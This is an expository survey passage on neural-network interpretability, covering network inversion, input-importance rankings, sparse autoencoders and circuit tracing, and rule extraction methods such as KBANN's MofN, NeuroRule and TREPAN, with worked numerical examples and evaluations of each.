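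Both answers are correct, because the output is 0.9 at every point on the line where x1 + x2 is about 3.2. Fixing one output places only one condition on all the inputs. In a network with 960 inputs, like ALVINN, that usually leaves 959 directions in which the input can change without affecting that output. Hidden layers can add more solutions, since quite different patterns may lead to the same answer. Linden and Kindermann recognised that the result was not unique and depended on the starting point. They proposed inversion as a tool for finding the features a network detects and for testing its reliability.

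Inverting a network by gradient search is better suited to exposing its errors than to showing what it treats as a typical road or digit. A very large number of images can produce the same output, so one inverted image cannot be taken as typical, but a single strange one is enough to prove that the network accepts something it should reject. In 2015, using gradient search among other methods, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune produced images that meant nothing to people but that image classifiers identified as familiar objects with more than 99 per cent confidence.

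### Ranking the inputs

Scientists who used networks to predict, say, the number of fish in a stream often wanted something simpler, a list of the inputs in order of importance. In 1991 David Garson published a way to calculate one from the weights. For each hidden unit, it divides the size of each input's weight by the total size of all the incoming weights, which gives that input's share of the unit. It multiplies the share by the size of the unit's weight to the output, adds up the results for each input, and converts the totals to percentages. In symbols, the importance of input i is proportional to

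Σ_j |v_j| × |w_ji| / (|w_j1| + |w_j2| + …),

where w_ji is the weight from input i to hidden unit j and v_j is the unit's weight to the output.

The following network has two inputs and two hidden units, with no biases.

| | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from x1 | 2 | 2 |
| Weight from x2 | 1 | −1 |
| Weight to the output | 1 | −1 |
| Share of x1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Share of x2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

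Both output weights have size 1, so x1 scores 4/3 and x2 scores 2/3. Garson's method gives x1 an importance of 67 per cent and x2 an importance of 33 per cent. But if the hidden units pass on their totals unchanged, the output is (2x1 + x2) − (2x1 − x2) = 2x2, and x1 has no effect. The method overstates x1's importance because it discards the signs of the weights, so it adds the strengths of x1's two paths even though they cancel.

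In 2004, the ecologists Julian Olden, Michael Joy and Russell Death tested the method on simulated data, in which they had set how strongly each input was related to the answer. Earlier comparisons had used real ecological data, for which nobody knew the true importance of each input. Garson's method did worst of those they compared, although it was the most common in their field. The best method multiplied the weights along each path, kept the signs and added up the products. Its rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking, compared with 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods.

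In the example, this signed method correctly gives x1 a score of 2 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 0 and x2 a score of 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. But it can also fail when the hidden units are curved. If both are tanh units and x2 is 0.5, the output is 0.92 when x1 is 0 but only 0.08 when x1 is 1. So x1 changes the output elevenfold despite its score of zero, because a large x1 pushes both hidden units near their maximum, where x2 hardly changes them. Olden and colleagues had defined importance by correlation, which suits a method that adds up linear effects. Their test is therefore strong evidence against Garson's method, but weaker evidence that its replacement works on problems where inputs interact. In exclusive-or, for example, x1 raises or lowers the output depending on x2, so no single score can describe its effect.

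### Robinson's objection to reading single units

David Robinson, who studied how the brain controls eye movements, argued in 1992 that looking for the meaning of single hidden units was mostly a waste of time. In *Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function*, he observed that engineers use networks for problems too complex for conventional methods and do not expect the hidden units to make sense. Yet neurophysiologists spend their careers recording from one brain cell at a time. He wrote that hidden units contain only "bits and scraps of signals", which reveal little about what the network does and nothing about how it does it.

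Researchers also cannot predict what any one unit will do from an exact mathematical description of the system's function. Robinson used simple eye-movement networks to suggest that units become harder to interpret as the task becomes more complex. He concluded that trying to explain real neural networks cell by cell is futile, and that researchers may have to settle for understanding the brain at higher levels.

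In an invented example, one unit's activation is 0.6 times the eye's position plus 0.3 times its velocity, and another's is 0.2 times the position plus 0.9 times the velocity. Neither unit represents position or velocity alone. But 1.875 times the first minus 0.625 times the second is exactly the position, so a later unit can recover it with two weights. Robinson's objection is right about each unit here, but the two can be understood together.

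The early networks partly support his view. Hinton's nationality unit and ALVINN's edge detectors show that some single units can be interpreted, but both networks were small, and he had said that interpretability declines with complexity. NETtalk fits his view better, because Sejnowski and Rosenberg had already concluded that stable properties are found in groups of units rather than in single units or the whole network.

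Four years before Robinson's paper, David Zipser and Richard Andersen published work that counters the charge that recording from single cells is futile. They trained a network to work out where an object was relative to the head, from its position on the retina and the direction of the eyes. Many hidden units responded to the object's position with a strength that depended on where the eyes pointed, and cells in a monkey's parietal cortex behaved similarly. Such a mixed response looks odd in a single cell, but it makes sense in a network that combines the two signals. A recording alone does not explain what a unit does, but it can be worthwhile if a researcher has a theory of what the group computes.

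The dispute continued with much larger networks. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described units in image classifiers that detected curves, and claimed that meaningful features could be found throughout such networks. Freiesleben disagrees in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023). He says part of a network represents a concept only if it meets two conditions: it becomes active when an instance of the concept appears, and removing or altering it removes or alters the concept's role in the network's predictions. He finds that units often respond only weakly to the concepts people assign to them, and do not play the corresponding role in predictions. By this standard, Hinton's weights establish the first condition for "English" and "Italian". He would have had to disable unit 1 and check whether the network confused the two families to establish the second.

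### Sparse features and circuits

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability now largely accept that single units are the wrong place to look for concepts. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) calls a unit *polysemantic* if it responds to several, often unrelated concepts, and defines a *feature* as a direction in the space of activations. In the eye-movement example, the directions for position and velocity are features, and the two units are polysemantic. The hard part is finding such directions without knowing the concepts beforehand.

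The most widely used tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It describes a list of activations a as a weighted sum of directions d_i from a large dictionary, usually with many more directions than there are units. Training looks for directions and strengths f_i that minimise

‖a − Σ f_i d_i‖² + λ Σ f_i, with every f_i at least 0.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards keeping the features' total strength low, which leaves most features off for any one input.

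For example, two units might represent three concepts, with the direction (1, 0) for French text, (0, 1) for legal text and (0.71, 0.71) for recipes. Unit 1 then responds to both French and recipes, and unit 2 to both legal text and recipes. An autoencoder with the right dictionary separates the concepts by describing (1, 0) as French and (0.71, 0.71) as a recipe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the extraction of features from networks with billions of parameters to mid-2024. This is progress on Robinson's problem because it finds readable patterns in networks whose individual units respond to several concepts.

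The same example shows how the method can go wrong. A French legal text produces the activations (1, 1). The autoencoder could represent this as French plus legal, with a total strength of 2, or as a recipe alone, with a strength of 1.41. Both match the activations, but the penalty favours the recipe. The description with the lowest total strength is not necessarily the one the network uses.

Barez and colleagues list several known failures, including features that never switch on, duplicates, and features that absorb one another. The dictionary can also vary with the autoencoder's random starting weights. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two autoencoders trained on the same part of a language model, with about 131,000 features each, shared only about 30 per cent of them. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's three networks had nearly the same clusters despite their different weights,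 but autoencoders can produce different features even from the same network. Finding a feature in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network depends on it.

Researchers therefore also trace *circuits*, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define as the smallest parts of a network that perform a given task. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this in 2025 for one of its language models. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found features for Texas between the ones for Dallas and the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. For that sentence, this meets both of Freiesleben's conditions, which reading weights or clustering activations could not do.

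The researchers worked with a simplified substitute for the model that produced the same output as the original only about half the time. For each sentence, they added corrections to make up the difference, but these corrections remained unexplained. They reported that the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Another approach is to make the network readable from the start, as Hinton did with weight decay. In late 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with nearly all of their weights held at zero. The circuits for simple tasks were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with similar overall performance, and some were small enough to follow by hand. Such models take much more computation to train than equally capable ordinary ones, and studying them does not explain the networks already in use.

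A circuit found this way can show that a network uses a certain mechanism on certain inputs, but researchers cannot yet rule out that the network uses a different mechanism on other inputs. Someone would need to rule that out before letting the network act unsupervised. Barez and colleagues warn that partial understanding can create false confidence, and say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures.

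## How were if-then rules read from a network's weights?

An if-then rule has to state exactly when a hidden unit comes on, whereas a label such as "responds to vowels" gives only a rough idea of what the unit does. Finding that exact condition for a single threshold unit takes only arithmetic on its weights, and most of the early decompositional methods start from this fact.

### Gallant's connectionist expert systems

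Between 1985 and 1988 Stephen Gallant, of Northeastern University, developed expert systems that used a trained network instead of hand-written rules like MYCIN's. *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (Gallant, 1987) describes one called MACIE, short for "matrix controlled inference engine". The matrix is the network's table of whole-number weights. MACIE draws conclusions from incomplete information, requests missing facts and justifies its conclusions with if-then rules, although the network contains no such rules.

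One of his examples has three inputs, each +1 for true or −1 for false, and three possible conclusions. The network's output is the conclusion with the highest total.

| Conclusion | Constant | Weight of V1 | Weight of V2 | Weight of V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 |
| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 |

Suppose the user knows only that V2 is true. Counting the unknown inputs as 0, the totals for G1, G2 and G3 are 1, −3 and 4, so G3 is 7 ahead of G2. The unknown inputs can narrow that gap by at most |2 − 3| + |−5 − (−4)| = 2, so MACIE can already rule out G2. It then prompts the user for V3. The answer is G1 if V3 is true and G3 if V3 is false, whatever the value of V1.

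"If V2 and V3, then G1" is therefore a valid rule, but it is longer than necessary. When V3 is true, G1 leads G3 by 7 − V1 − V2, which is at least 5, and leads G2 by 11 + 3·V2, which is at least 8. The shorter rule "If V3, then G1" is therefore enough, and it is a better explanation because it leaves out V2, which made no difference to the result.

Gallant's main test was an imaginary lemonade factory with eight unreliable instruments and nine possible diagnoses. Each instrument gave a wrong reading between 5 and 25 per cent of the time. In a test that gave extra weight to dangerous faults, the network scored about 81 per cent, while always choosing the most common answer would have scored 51 per cent. The network had no hidden units, so it computed each diagnosis directly from the instrument readings.

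Hidden units make rules harder to verify. Craven and Shavlik's *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* describes how Gallant later tested a candidate rule on a network with hidden units. He fixed the inputs named in the rule, let the others take any value, and worked out the range of possible activations for each unit, layer by layer. This test never accepts a false rule, but it can reject a true one. Suppose one hidden unit's activation equals an input x, another's equals 1 − x, and the output fires if their sum exceeds 0.5. The sum is always 1, so the output always fires. But the test treats the two units as independent, each with a range from 0 to 1, so it allows for an impossible sum of 0 and rejects the true rule that the output fires.

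### Searching for sets of inputs that are enough

LiMin Fu's KT algorithm, from the early 1990s, extracts rules for each hidden and output unit separately. It searches for sets of inputs whose weights guarantee that the unit fires, whatever the values of the other inputs.

A unit with a threshold of 11 might have six inputs, A to F, that are each 0 or 1. The weights of A, B and C are 6, and those of D, E and F are 1. Any two of A, B and C give a total of 12, so each of the three pairs is a rule. Any one of them with D, E and F gives only 9, so every set that exceeds 11 contains one of these pairs. The three rules can be combined into one, "at least 2 of A, B and C", which describes the unit exactly. Researchers call this an *M-of-N rule*.

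Inputs with negative weights enter the rules as "not". Craven and Shavlik give a unit with weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 on inputs x1 to x5 and a threshold of 9. The search finds three rules:

- x1 and x2 and x3
- x1 and x2 and not x5
- x1 and x3 and not x5

Under these rules, x1 must be true along with at least two of x2, x3 and "not x5". The fourth input, whose weight is 0, appears in none of them.

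The signs of the weights greatly reduce the number of rules to consider. In general, an input can appear in a rule as true, appear as false or be absent, so n inputs allow 3^n possible rules, or about 3.5 billion for 20 inputs. If the sign shows which way each input pushes the unit, only two options remain for each input, and the number falls to 2^20, or about a million. The sizes of the weights narrow the search further. If the input with the largest weight cannot make the unit fire alone, no other single input can.

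The search still grows exponentially, and so can the number of rules it produces. Suppose a unit has ten inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 4.5. One short rule describes it, "at least 5 of the 10". A list of separate conjunctions needs one for each set of five inputs, which makes C(10, 5) = 252. For "at least 10 of 20", the number is 184,756.

Researchers therefore limited the length of the rules. Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano, who in 1988 extracted rules from a network for medical diagnosis, allowed at most four conditions per rule and considered only combinations that occurred in the training data. They still obtained more than 400 rules for one of the network's 23 outputs. With the same four-condition limit, the search would find no rules for the "5 of 10" unit, although it fires for 638 of the 1,024 possible inputs.

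Another way to find M-of-N rules is to compare a unit's weights with ideal ones. Alexander and Mozer (1995), in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, use templates in which every input named in the rule has the same weight p (or −p for "not") and all other weights are 0. The template for "2 of A, B and C" has a threshold of 1.5p. For the six-input unit above, this template fits best when p is about 6.6, and the squared differences between its weights and threshold and the unit's then total 5.3. The best fit for "all of A, B and C" has a total of 8.2, so "2 of 3" is the better description. The number of possible templates grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this method also needs an efficient way to search.

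### Rules in, rules out

Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik, at the University of Wisconsin, made the task easier by starting with a network that people could already read. Their system KBANN, described in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (1994), turns existing rules into a network. Backpropagation then corrects the network using examples, and a separate algorithm, MofN, turns the corrected network back into rules.

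KBANN creates a unit for each conclusion in the rules. For example, "C if I and J" can become a unit with weights of 4 from I and J and a threshold of 6, so that it activates only when both are true. If either input were enough, the threshold would be 2. For "not H", the weight is −4 and the threshold is −2. KBANN also adds connections with weights near zero from other inputs, so that training can introduce conditions missing from the original rules.

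Training disturbs the neat weights. MofN assumes that they still fall into groups, and that the inputs within a group are interchangeable. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, give six steps:

1. For each unit, group weights of similar size. The algorithm keeps merging the two closest groups until none are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
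3. Delete groups that never decide whether the unit fires.
4. Keep the remaining weights fixed and retrain the biases, since the earlier steps may have changed when the units fire.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with a threshold.
6. Where possible, replace the weights and threshold with plain M-of-N conditions.

Suppose training has left the six-input unit with weights of 6.1, 6.0, 5.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. Grouping and averaging turn these back into 6, 6, 6, 1, 1 and 1. A, B and C can contribute 0, 6, 12 or 18, and D, E and F add at most 3, which never moves the total across the threshold of 11. MofN therefore deletes D, E and F. The remaining rule, "6 × (the number true among A, B and C) is more than 11", simplifies to "at least 2 of A, B and C", so MofN never has to list the pairs.

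Some units need more than one rule. In an example from the 1993 paper, a unit fires if

5.1 × (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y, Z) > 10.

This simplifies to three rules: at least 2 of B to E; at least 1 of B to E and at least 2 of X, Y and Z; or all of X, Y and Z. Describing the same unit with plain conjunctions would take 6 + 12 + 1 = 19 rules. If the last step would produce more than five rules, MofN keeps the weighted version.

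Deleting groups, like skeletonization, can discard a part that matters only in rare cases. MofN first calculates which groups cannot change a unit's state. It then switches off each remaining group for every training example, and deletes the group if the unit's state never changes.

### Finding genes with nine rules

Towell and Shavlik tested MofN on two problems from molecular biology. Both involve strings of DNA, written with the letters A, G, T and C.

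| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Recognise where a cell starts to read a gene | Recognise the borders between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out |
| Examples | 106, half of them promoters | 1,000, chosen at random from 3,190 |
| Length of each string | 57 letters | 60 letters |
| Starting rules | 14, from the biological literature | 21, from textbooks |
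| Accuracy of the starting rules | 50% | 61% |

The starting rules for promoters required exact matches, which was so strict that no promoter met them. Their 50 per cent accuracy came entirely from correctly rejecting the other strings.

Training improved on them greatly. In a 1990 test, Towell, Shavlik and Michiel Noordewier trained on 105 of the 106 promoter examples, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every example. The KBANN networks misclassified 4 examples, ordinary networks misclassified 8, and ID3, a method that learns decision trees from data, misclassified 19.

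In 1993, Towell and Shavlik tested whether converting the networks back into rules preserved that accuracy. They divided the examples into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the remaining part, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. On promoters, the MofN rules did not differ significantly in accuracy from the networks. They were significantly more accurate than the rules from subset search, from C4.5 (a successor to ID3), and from two programs that combined the starting rules with the examples without using a network. On splice junctions, only the subset rules were clearly worse. The networks, the MofN rules and C4.5 did not differ significantly, so training a network first gave no significant gain in accuracy over learning rules directly.

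The methods differed most in the number of rules they produced. Subset search, even with limits, produced an average of 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. A network of about 3,000 connections, trained on all the promoter examples, yielded nine MofN rules.

Those nine rules are short but not simple. Towell and Shavlik themselves call them "somewhat murky". One of them gives points for letters in an eight-letter window and holds if the total is above 10. A in the third place, A in the fifth and T in the seventh earn 3.8 points each, or 11.4 together. The second place then changes the total as follows:

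| Letter in second place | Points | Total | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 3.8 | 15.2 | Yes |
| G | 3.0 | 14.4 | Yes |
| C | 0 | 11.4 | Yes |
| A | −3.0 | 8.4 | No |

The starting rule that lists the same four letters required a T here. The extracted rule also allows G or C and rejects the string only if it has an A. A biologist can check a claim like this, and Towell and Shavlik note that biologists already used similar tables of weights. The networks had also learned to ignore all the starting rules about the twist of the DNA. A program that revised the rules without a network dropped them too, which suggests that the data gave those rules little support and that MofN had not lost them.

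The rules reproduced the networks' correct answers much better than their mistakes. On the training examples, the MofN rules agreed with the network 99 per cent of the time for promoters and 93 per cent for splice junctions, while the subset rules agreed 87 and 86 per cent of the time. But when the network was wrong, the MofN rules agreed with it only 10 and 31 per cent of the time. There are only two possible answers for promoters, so when the network got one wrong, the rules were right 90 per cent of the time. This is useful in a program for finding genes, but it makes the rules a poor guide to why the network fails.

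Towell and Shavlik think extraction removes small weights that fit chance patterns in the training data. They found support in the MONK's problems, a set of puzzles about 432 imaginary robots, each described by six features such as body shape and jacket colour. The second puzzle is to pick out robots for which exactly two of six statements are true. Expressing this with plain conjunctions takes 15 rules with six conditions each, but M-of-N conditions can express it as "at least 2 and not at least 3". When they gave KBANN slightly wrong starting rules, the MofN rules usually needed fewer examples than the network did to classify all 432 robots correctly.

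The same experiments showed a weakness of KBANN. Starting from rules makes a network easier to read after training, but wrong rules can prevent it from learning. For 7 of 15 wrong versions of the second puzzle's rules, the network could not learn even its training examples. Networks with random starting weights reliably learned the puzzle from 47 per cent of the robots.

The DNA problems may also have suited MofN unusually well. Towell and Shavlik point out that a promoter works if enough chemical bonds form between the DNA and a protein, at any of several sites. An M-of-N rule expresses this kind of condition, where enough of several things must be true, but other subjects may not have this structure.

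### Units that are neither on nor off

Subset search and MofN both round a unit's activation to 0 or 1, which can give the wrong answer when the units are logistic. Suppose an output fires if 6·h1 + 6·h2 exceeds 5, where h1 and h2 are the activations of two hidden units. The extracted rule is "h1 or h2". If both activations are 0.45, they round to 0, so the output should stay off according to the rule. But the weighted sum is 5.4, so the output fires.

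Towell and Shavlik considered it a mild assumption that units are close to 0 or 1, because a steeper logistic function pushes them toward those values. When a unit's total input exceeds its threshold by 1, its activation is 0.73 with the ordinary function and 0.993 with one five times as steep. MofN uses at least that slope when it retrains the biases. This makes the rules consistent with the altered network, but the units in the original network still respond gradually.

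MofN also assumes that units keep their meanings during training. A rule for the unit that began as "minus-10 region" keeps that name. Towell and Shavlik examined their trained networks and found that the meanings were usually stable. But they warn that if a network lacks a unit for a concept the task requires, training may change an existing unit to represent it. The rule would then keep a name that no longer fits, which could mislead a reader more than having no name.

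Thrun objected in 1995 that such methods depend on special networks or special training, and that ordinary backpropagation produces distributed representations. Rounding a half-active unit in such a network may destroy information. He instead proposed validity interval analysis, which tests rules against the network as a whole. Towell and Shavlik had already conceded part of this point in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, their 1991 paper on MofN, where they write that randomly configured networks violate the method's assumptions. Craven and Shavlik later extended MofN to ordinary networks, but they had to change the training so that the weights would form groups.

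Thrun's objection is sound. It means that the fidelity of the extracted rules cannot be assumed, though it does not prove the rules wrong. The DNA experiments measured fidelity, but on networks that were initially built from rules.

### Pruning first, then sorting the activations

Rudy Setiono and Huan Liu did not require units to be on or off. Their method NeuroRule, published with Hongjun Lu in 1995, allows each hidden unit a few typical levels of activation:

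1. Train the network with a penalty on its weights, and prune connections as long as it stays accurate enough.
2. Record each hidden unit's activation for the training examples, group nearby values, and replace each value with its group's average. If the network's accuracy falls too far, use narrower groups.
3. List every combination of these levels, compute the output for each, and find rules that link the levels to the output.
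4. Find rules that link the inputs to each level, and substitute them into the rules for the output.

In an invented example, pruning leaves two hidden units, h1 = tanh(x1 + x2 − 1) and h2 = tanh(2·x3 − 1), where each input is 0 or 1. The network outputs "yes" if 2·h1 + h2 is above 0. The first unit can take three values and the second can take two, which makes six combinations.

| h1 | h2 | 2·h1 + h2 | Answer |
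|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 (x1 and x2) | 0.76 (x3) | 2.28 | Yes |
| 0.76 (x1 and x2) | −0.76 (not x3) | 0.76 | Yes |
| 0 (only one of x1, x2) | 0.76 (x3) | 0.76 | Yes |
| 0 (only one of x1, x2) | −0.76 (not x3) | −0.76 | No |
| −0.76 (neither) | 0.76 (x3) | −0.76 | No |
| −0.76 (neither) | −0.76 (not x3) | −2.28 | No |

The answer is "yes" if x1 and x2 are both true, or if one of them is true along with x3. In other words, at least two of the three inputs must be true. A method that allowed h1 only two levels and counted 0 as off would give the wrong answer for two of the eight possible inputs.

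Rounding each hidden unit's activation to one of a few levels can handle half-active units, but only if the activations fall into a few groups. Six hidden units with four levels each already have 4,096 combinations, so the method depends on pruning to leave few units, with few inputs to each. Pruning and rounding also change the network, so the rules describe the smaller network that results. Someone who has to explain a network already in use would need to show that the smaller one agrees with it. Duch's online overview, *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, lists a later method of Setiono's, from 2000, that extracts M-of-N rules from pruned networks but needs binary inputs.

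### Networks that are formulas

The rules produced by each of these methods do not fully match the network. Some researchers tried to fix this by restricting the network during training. Duch describes two examples from the 1990s. Clayton McMillan, Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky trained a network called RuleNet, extracted rules from its weights, put the rules back into the network, and repeated the cycle. This worked only for a network specially designed to convert one string of symbols into another. Masumi Ishikawa added a penalty to the training error for each hidden unit, proportional to the smaller of h and 1 − h, where h is the unit's activation. A unit at 0.45 then adds far more to the error than one at 0.02, so training pushes the units towards 0 or 1. Duch considers this a good method, but says that finding a suitable starting network takes many experiments.

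Carlos Leandro goes further, with networks in which every unit is itself a logical operation. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, uses a logic named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, in which statements can be partly true. A truth value is any number from 0 to 1, and the basic operations are

- not x = 1 − x
- x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- x or y = min(1, x + y).

If x is 0.7 true and y is 0.6 true, "x and y" is 0.3 true and "x or y" is 1, or fully true. A unit that adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, then cuts the total off below 0 and above 1, computes "x and y" exactly when it has two weights of 1 and a bias of −1. With the same weights and a bias of 0, it computes "x or y". A weight of −1 puts "not" in front of an input, provided the bias changes to match. So if all the weights are −1, 0 or 1 and the biases fit, a reader can write down the network as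 an exact logical formula, even for partly true inputs.

Such a network is hard to train because backpropagation changes weights by small amounts and the formula needs whole numbers. Leandro compared three ways of driving the weights to whole numbers and tested each ten times on six data sets. Two always ended with whole numbers, but usually in combinations that matched no single operation, so he had to approximate those units. The third produced the only network he could read as a formula without approximation, in one trial on the third MONK's problem.

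That formula is "not (body shape or jacket colour)", which presumably means that the robot has neither an octagonal body nor a blue jacket. It was right for 97.2 per cent of the test cases. The errors probably occur because the formula lacks part of the puzzle's true rule, which also accepts robots with a green jacket and a sword. Twelve of the 432 robots have a green jacket, a sword and an octagonal body, and 12 errors in 432 would give that accuracy. Leandro attributes the errors to noise in the data, but the original puzzle has noise only in its training examples. The formula is short enough for a reader to find the missing part.

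Average results were much worse. Over ten trials, the method that found this formula was right 71.4 per cent of the time on the same puzzle. On the first MONK's problem, the three methods averaged between 56 and 60 per cent. According to Towell and Shavlik, the 23 learning systems that Thrun and colleagues reported on in 1991 had averaged 88.8 per cent. A formula has perfect fidelity when it is the network itself, but in these tests such networks were much less accurate than the other systems.

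Leandro also presents a formula for diagnosing heart disease that uses 5 of 22 inputs and, he reports, is right for 85 per cent of test patients. The formula comes from a single trial, but his summary of ten trials of the same method on the same data lists an accuracy of 60 per cent in every one. The two figures cannot both describe the same set of trials, so the formula illustrates a readable network well but is weak evidence that the method works on medical data.

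## How were rules obtained by testing the network as a whole?

Leandro's networks were readable because he restricted them during training, which made most of them less accurate. Two methods from the mid-1990s leave the network unchanged and work without assigning meanings to its hidden units. TREPAN, by Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik, builds a decision tree from the network's outputs for as many inputs as it needs. Thrun's validity interval analysis proves that a rule holds for every input in a given range.

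### Growing a tree from the network's answers

An ordinary tree-learning program such as C4.5 starts with a fixed set of examples. It picks the question that best separates the classes, divides the examples by their answers, and repeats this for each group. The groups soon become small, so the program has little evidence for choosing questions lower in the tree. If every question splits its group in half, 1,000 examples end up in groups of about 31 after five questions.

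Craven and Shavlik avoided this shortage by having the network classify new inputs. TREPAN treats the network's answers as correct even where they are wrong. The name also stands for "trees parroting networks", according to Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, his doctoral thesis, which describes a later version of the method. The main steps are:

1. Have the network classify all the training examples, and start with a tree that consists of a single leaf.
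2. Pick the leaf where another question could raise the tree's fidelity most.
3. Choose a question for it, using the training examples that reach the leaf and enough new inputs to make at least 1,000 in total (10,000 in the thesis).
4. Add a new leaf for each answer, and close any leaf where nearly all inputs belong to one class.
5. Return to step 2 until no open leaves remain or the tree reaches a size limit set by the user.

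For step 2, TREPAN scores each leaf n by

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity(n) is the tree's estimated agreement with the network on those inputs. A leaf that receives 40 per cent of inputs and agrees with the network on 95 per cent of them scores 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A leaf that receives 5 per cent and agrees on half scores 0.025, so TREPAN expands that one first.

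The questions in step 3 are M-of-N conditions, like the rules that MofN reads from weights. TREPAN starts with the best single condition and tries two kinds of change. It can add a condition and keep M the same, or add a condition and raise M by one. It judges each version by its *information gain*, the amount by which the answer reduces uncertainty about the class. (The 1995 version used a variant of this measure.)

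Suppose the network outputs "yes" when at least 2 of x1, x2 and x3 are true, and all eight inputs are equally likely. Asking about x1 alone gains 0.19 bits. Asking whether at least 1 of x1 and x2 is true gains 0.31 bits, and asking whether at least 2 of x1, x2 and x3 are true gains 1 bit, which determines the output. TREPAN can therefore describe this network with one question, while a tree that asks about one input at a time needs five.

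TREPAN stops splitting a leaf when the inputs tested there show, at a chosen level of confidence, that at most a small share ε of the leaf's inputs belong to another class. According to the thesis, this takes z²(1 − ε)/ε inputs that all receive the same answer, where z depends on that level. For 95 per cent confidence and an ε of 0.05, z is 1.645 and the formula gives about 52 inputs. The 1995 experiments limited each tree to 15 questions, the number in a full tree four levels deep.

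### Making up the inputs

TREPAN estimates how often each feature takes each value in the training examples and draws new values with those frequencies, since most completely random inputs may look nothing like real data. For a continuous feature such as blood pressure, it in effect takes the value from a random training example and adds a little noise.

Every new input also has to reach the right leaf. In an example from the thesis, a leaf lies below two conditions, x1 > 0.4 and "at least 1 of: x1 < 0.6, x2 true". The value of x1 is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so once it is above 0.4, the chance that it is below 0.6 is 1/3. The chance that x2 is true is 1/2. TREPAN picks either x1 < 0.6 or x2 true to enforce, with probabilities in the same proportion (2/5 and 3/5), and then draws the remaining values freely.

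In Craven's own example, this procedure does not quite follow the joint distribution of the features given the constraints, although he writes that it does. Of the inputs TREPAN draws, 40 per cent satisfy both x1 < 0.6 and x2, compared with 25 per cent of all inputs that meet the constraints.

TREPAN does not use the same feature in two M-of-N questions on one path. If the questions shared features, finding an input that satisfies them all could be a hard search problem.

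### Four data sets

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems. The networks had to diagnose heart disease in 303 patients, find promoters in 468 strings of DNA, recognise stretches of DNA that code for proteins (20,000 examples), and identify the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes. The table compares TREPAN's trees with those built by C4.5, which learned directly from the data. Its figures all come from examples not used to train the networks or build the trees.

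| Data | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of TREPAN tree | Accuracy of C4.5 tree | Fidelity of TREPAN tree | Questions in TREPAN tree | Questions in C4.5 tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

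TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four problems, and significantly so on all but the promoters. They were also more accurate than those of ID2-of-3, which learns trees with M-of-N questions directly from the data, so M-of-N questions alone do not explain the improvement. The networks had learned something from the data that the ordinary tree learners missed, and TREPAN's trees kept part of it.

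The published figures allow an estimate of how many of the networks' mistakes the trees repeat, and so how far the trees can explain them. The promoter tree differs from its network on 14.3 per cent of the test examples, and because there are only two classes, exactly one of them is right each time. The network is 3.0 points more accurate overall, so the network alone is right on about 8.65 per cent of all test examples and the tree alone on about 5.65 per cent. Since the network is wrong on 9.4 per cent, the tree corrects about 60 per cent of its mistakes and repeats the other 40 per cent. The same calculation gives 58 per cent of mistakes repeated for protein coding, 83 per cent for voting and 90 per cent for heart disease. A doctor could therefore learn a good deal about the heart network's errors from its tree, much more than a biologist could learn about the promoter network's errors.

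The thesis adds two problems and allows trees of up to 31 questions. One was to assign stress to letters in English words, using data from NETtalk. On this problem, an improved version of ID2-of-3 was right 85.3 per cent of the time and TREPAN 83.9 per cent, a significant difference. But the ordinary trees averaged 137 questions and TREPAN's averaged 26, and the fidelity of TREPAN's trees was still rising with size.

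### How readable were the trees?

Counting a tree's questions understates how much a person has to read, because one M-of-N question can contain many conditions. In the thesis, the promoter trees averaged 11.7 questions containing 105.5 conditions in total, while C4.5's trees averaged 7.0 questions with one condition each.

A typical tree for protein coding in the thesis has only two questions, with conditions about codons, the three-letter units of the genetic code. The first question is whether at least 11 of 13 conditions hold, and the second is whether at least 14 of 28 do. Writing the second question as plain conjunctions would take about 40 million of them. The M-of-N form is far shorter, but few people could explain what it means.

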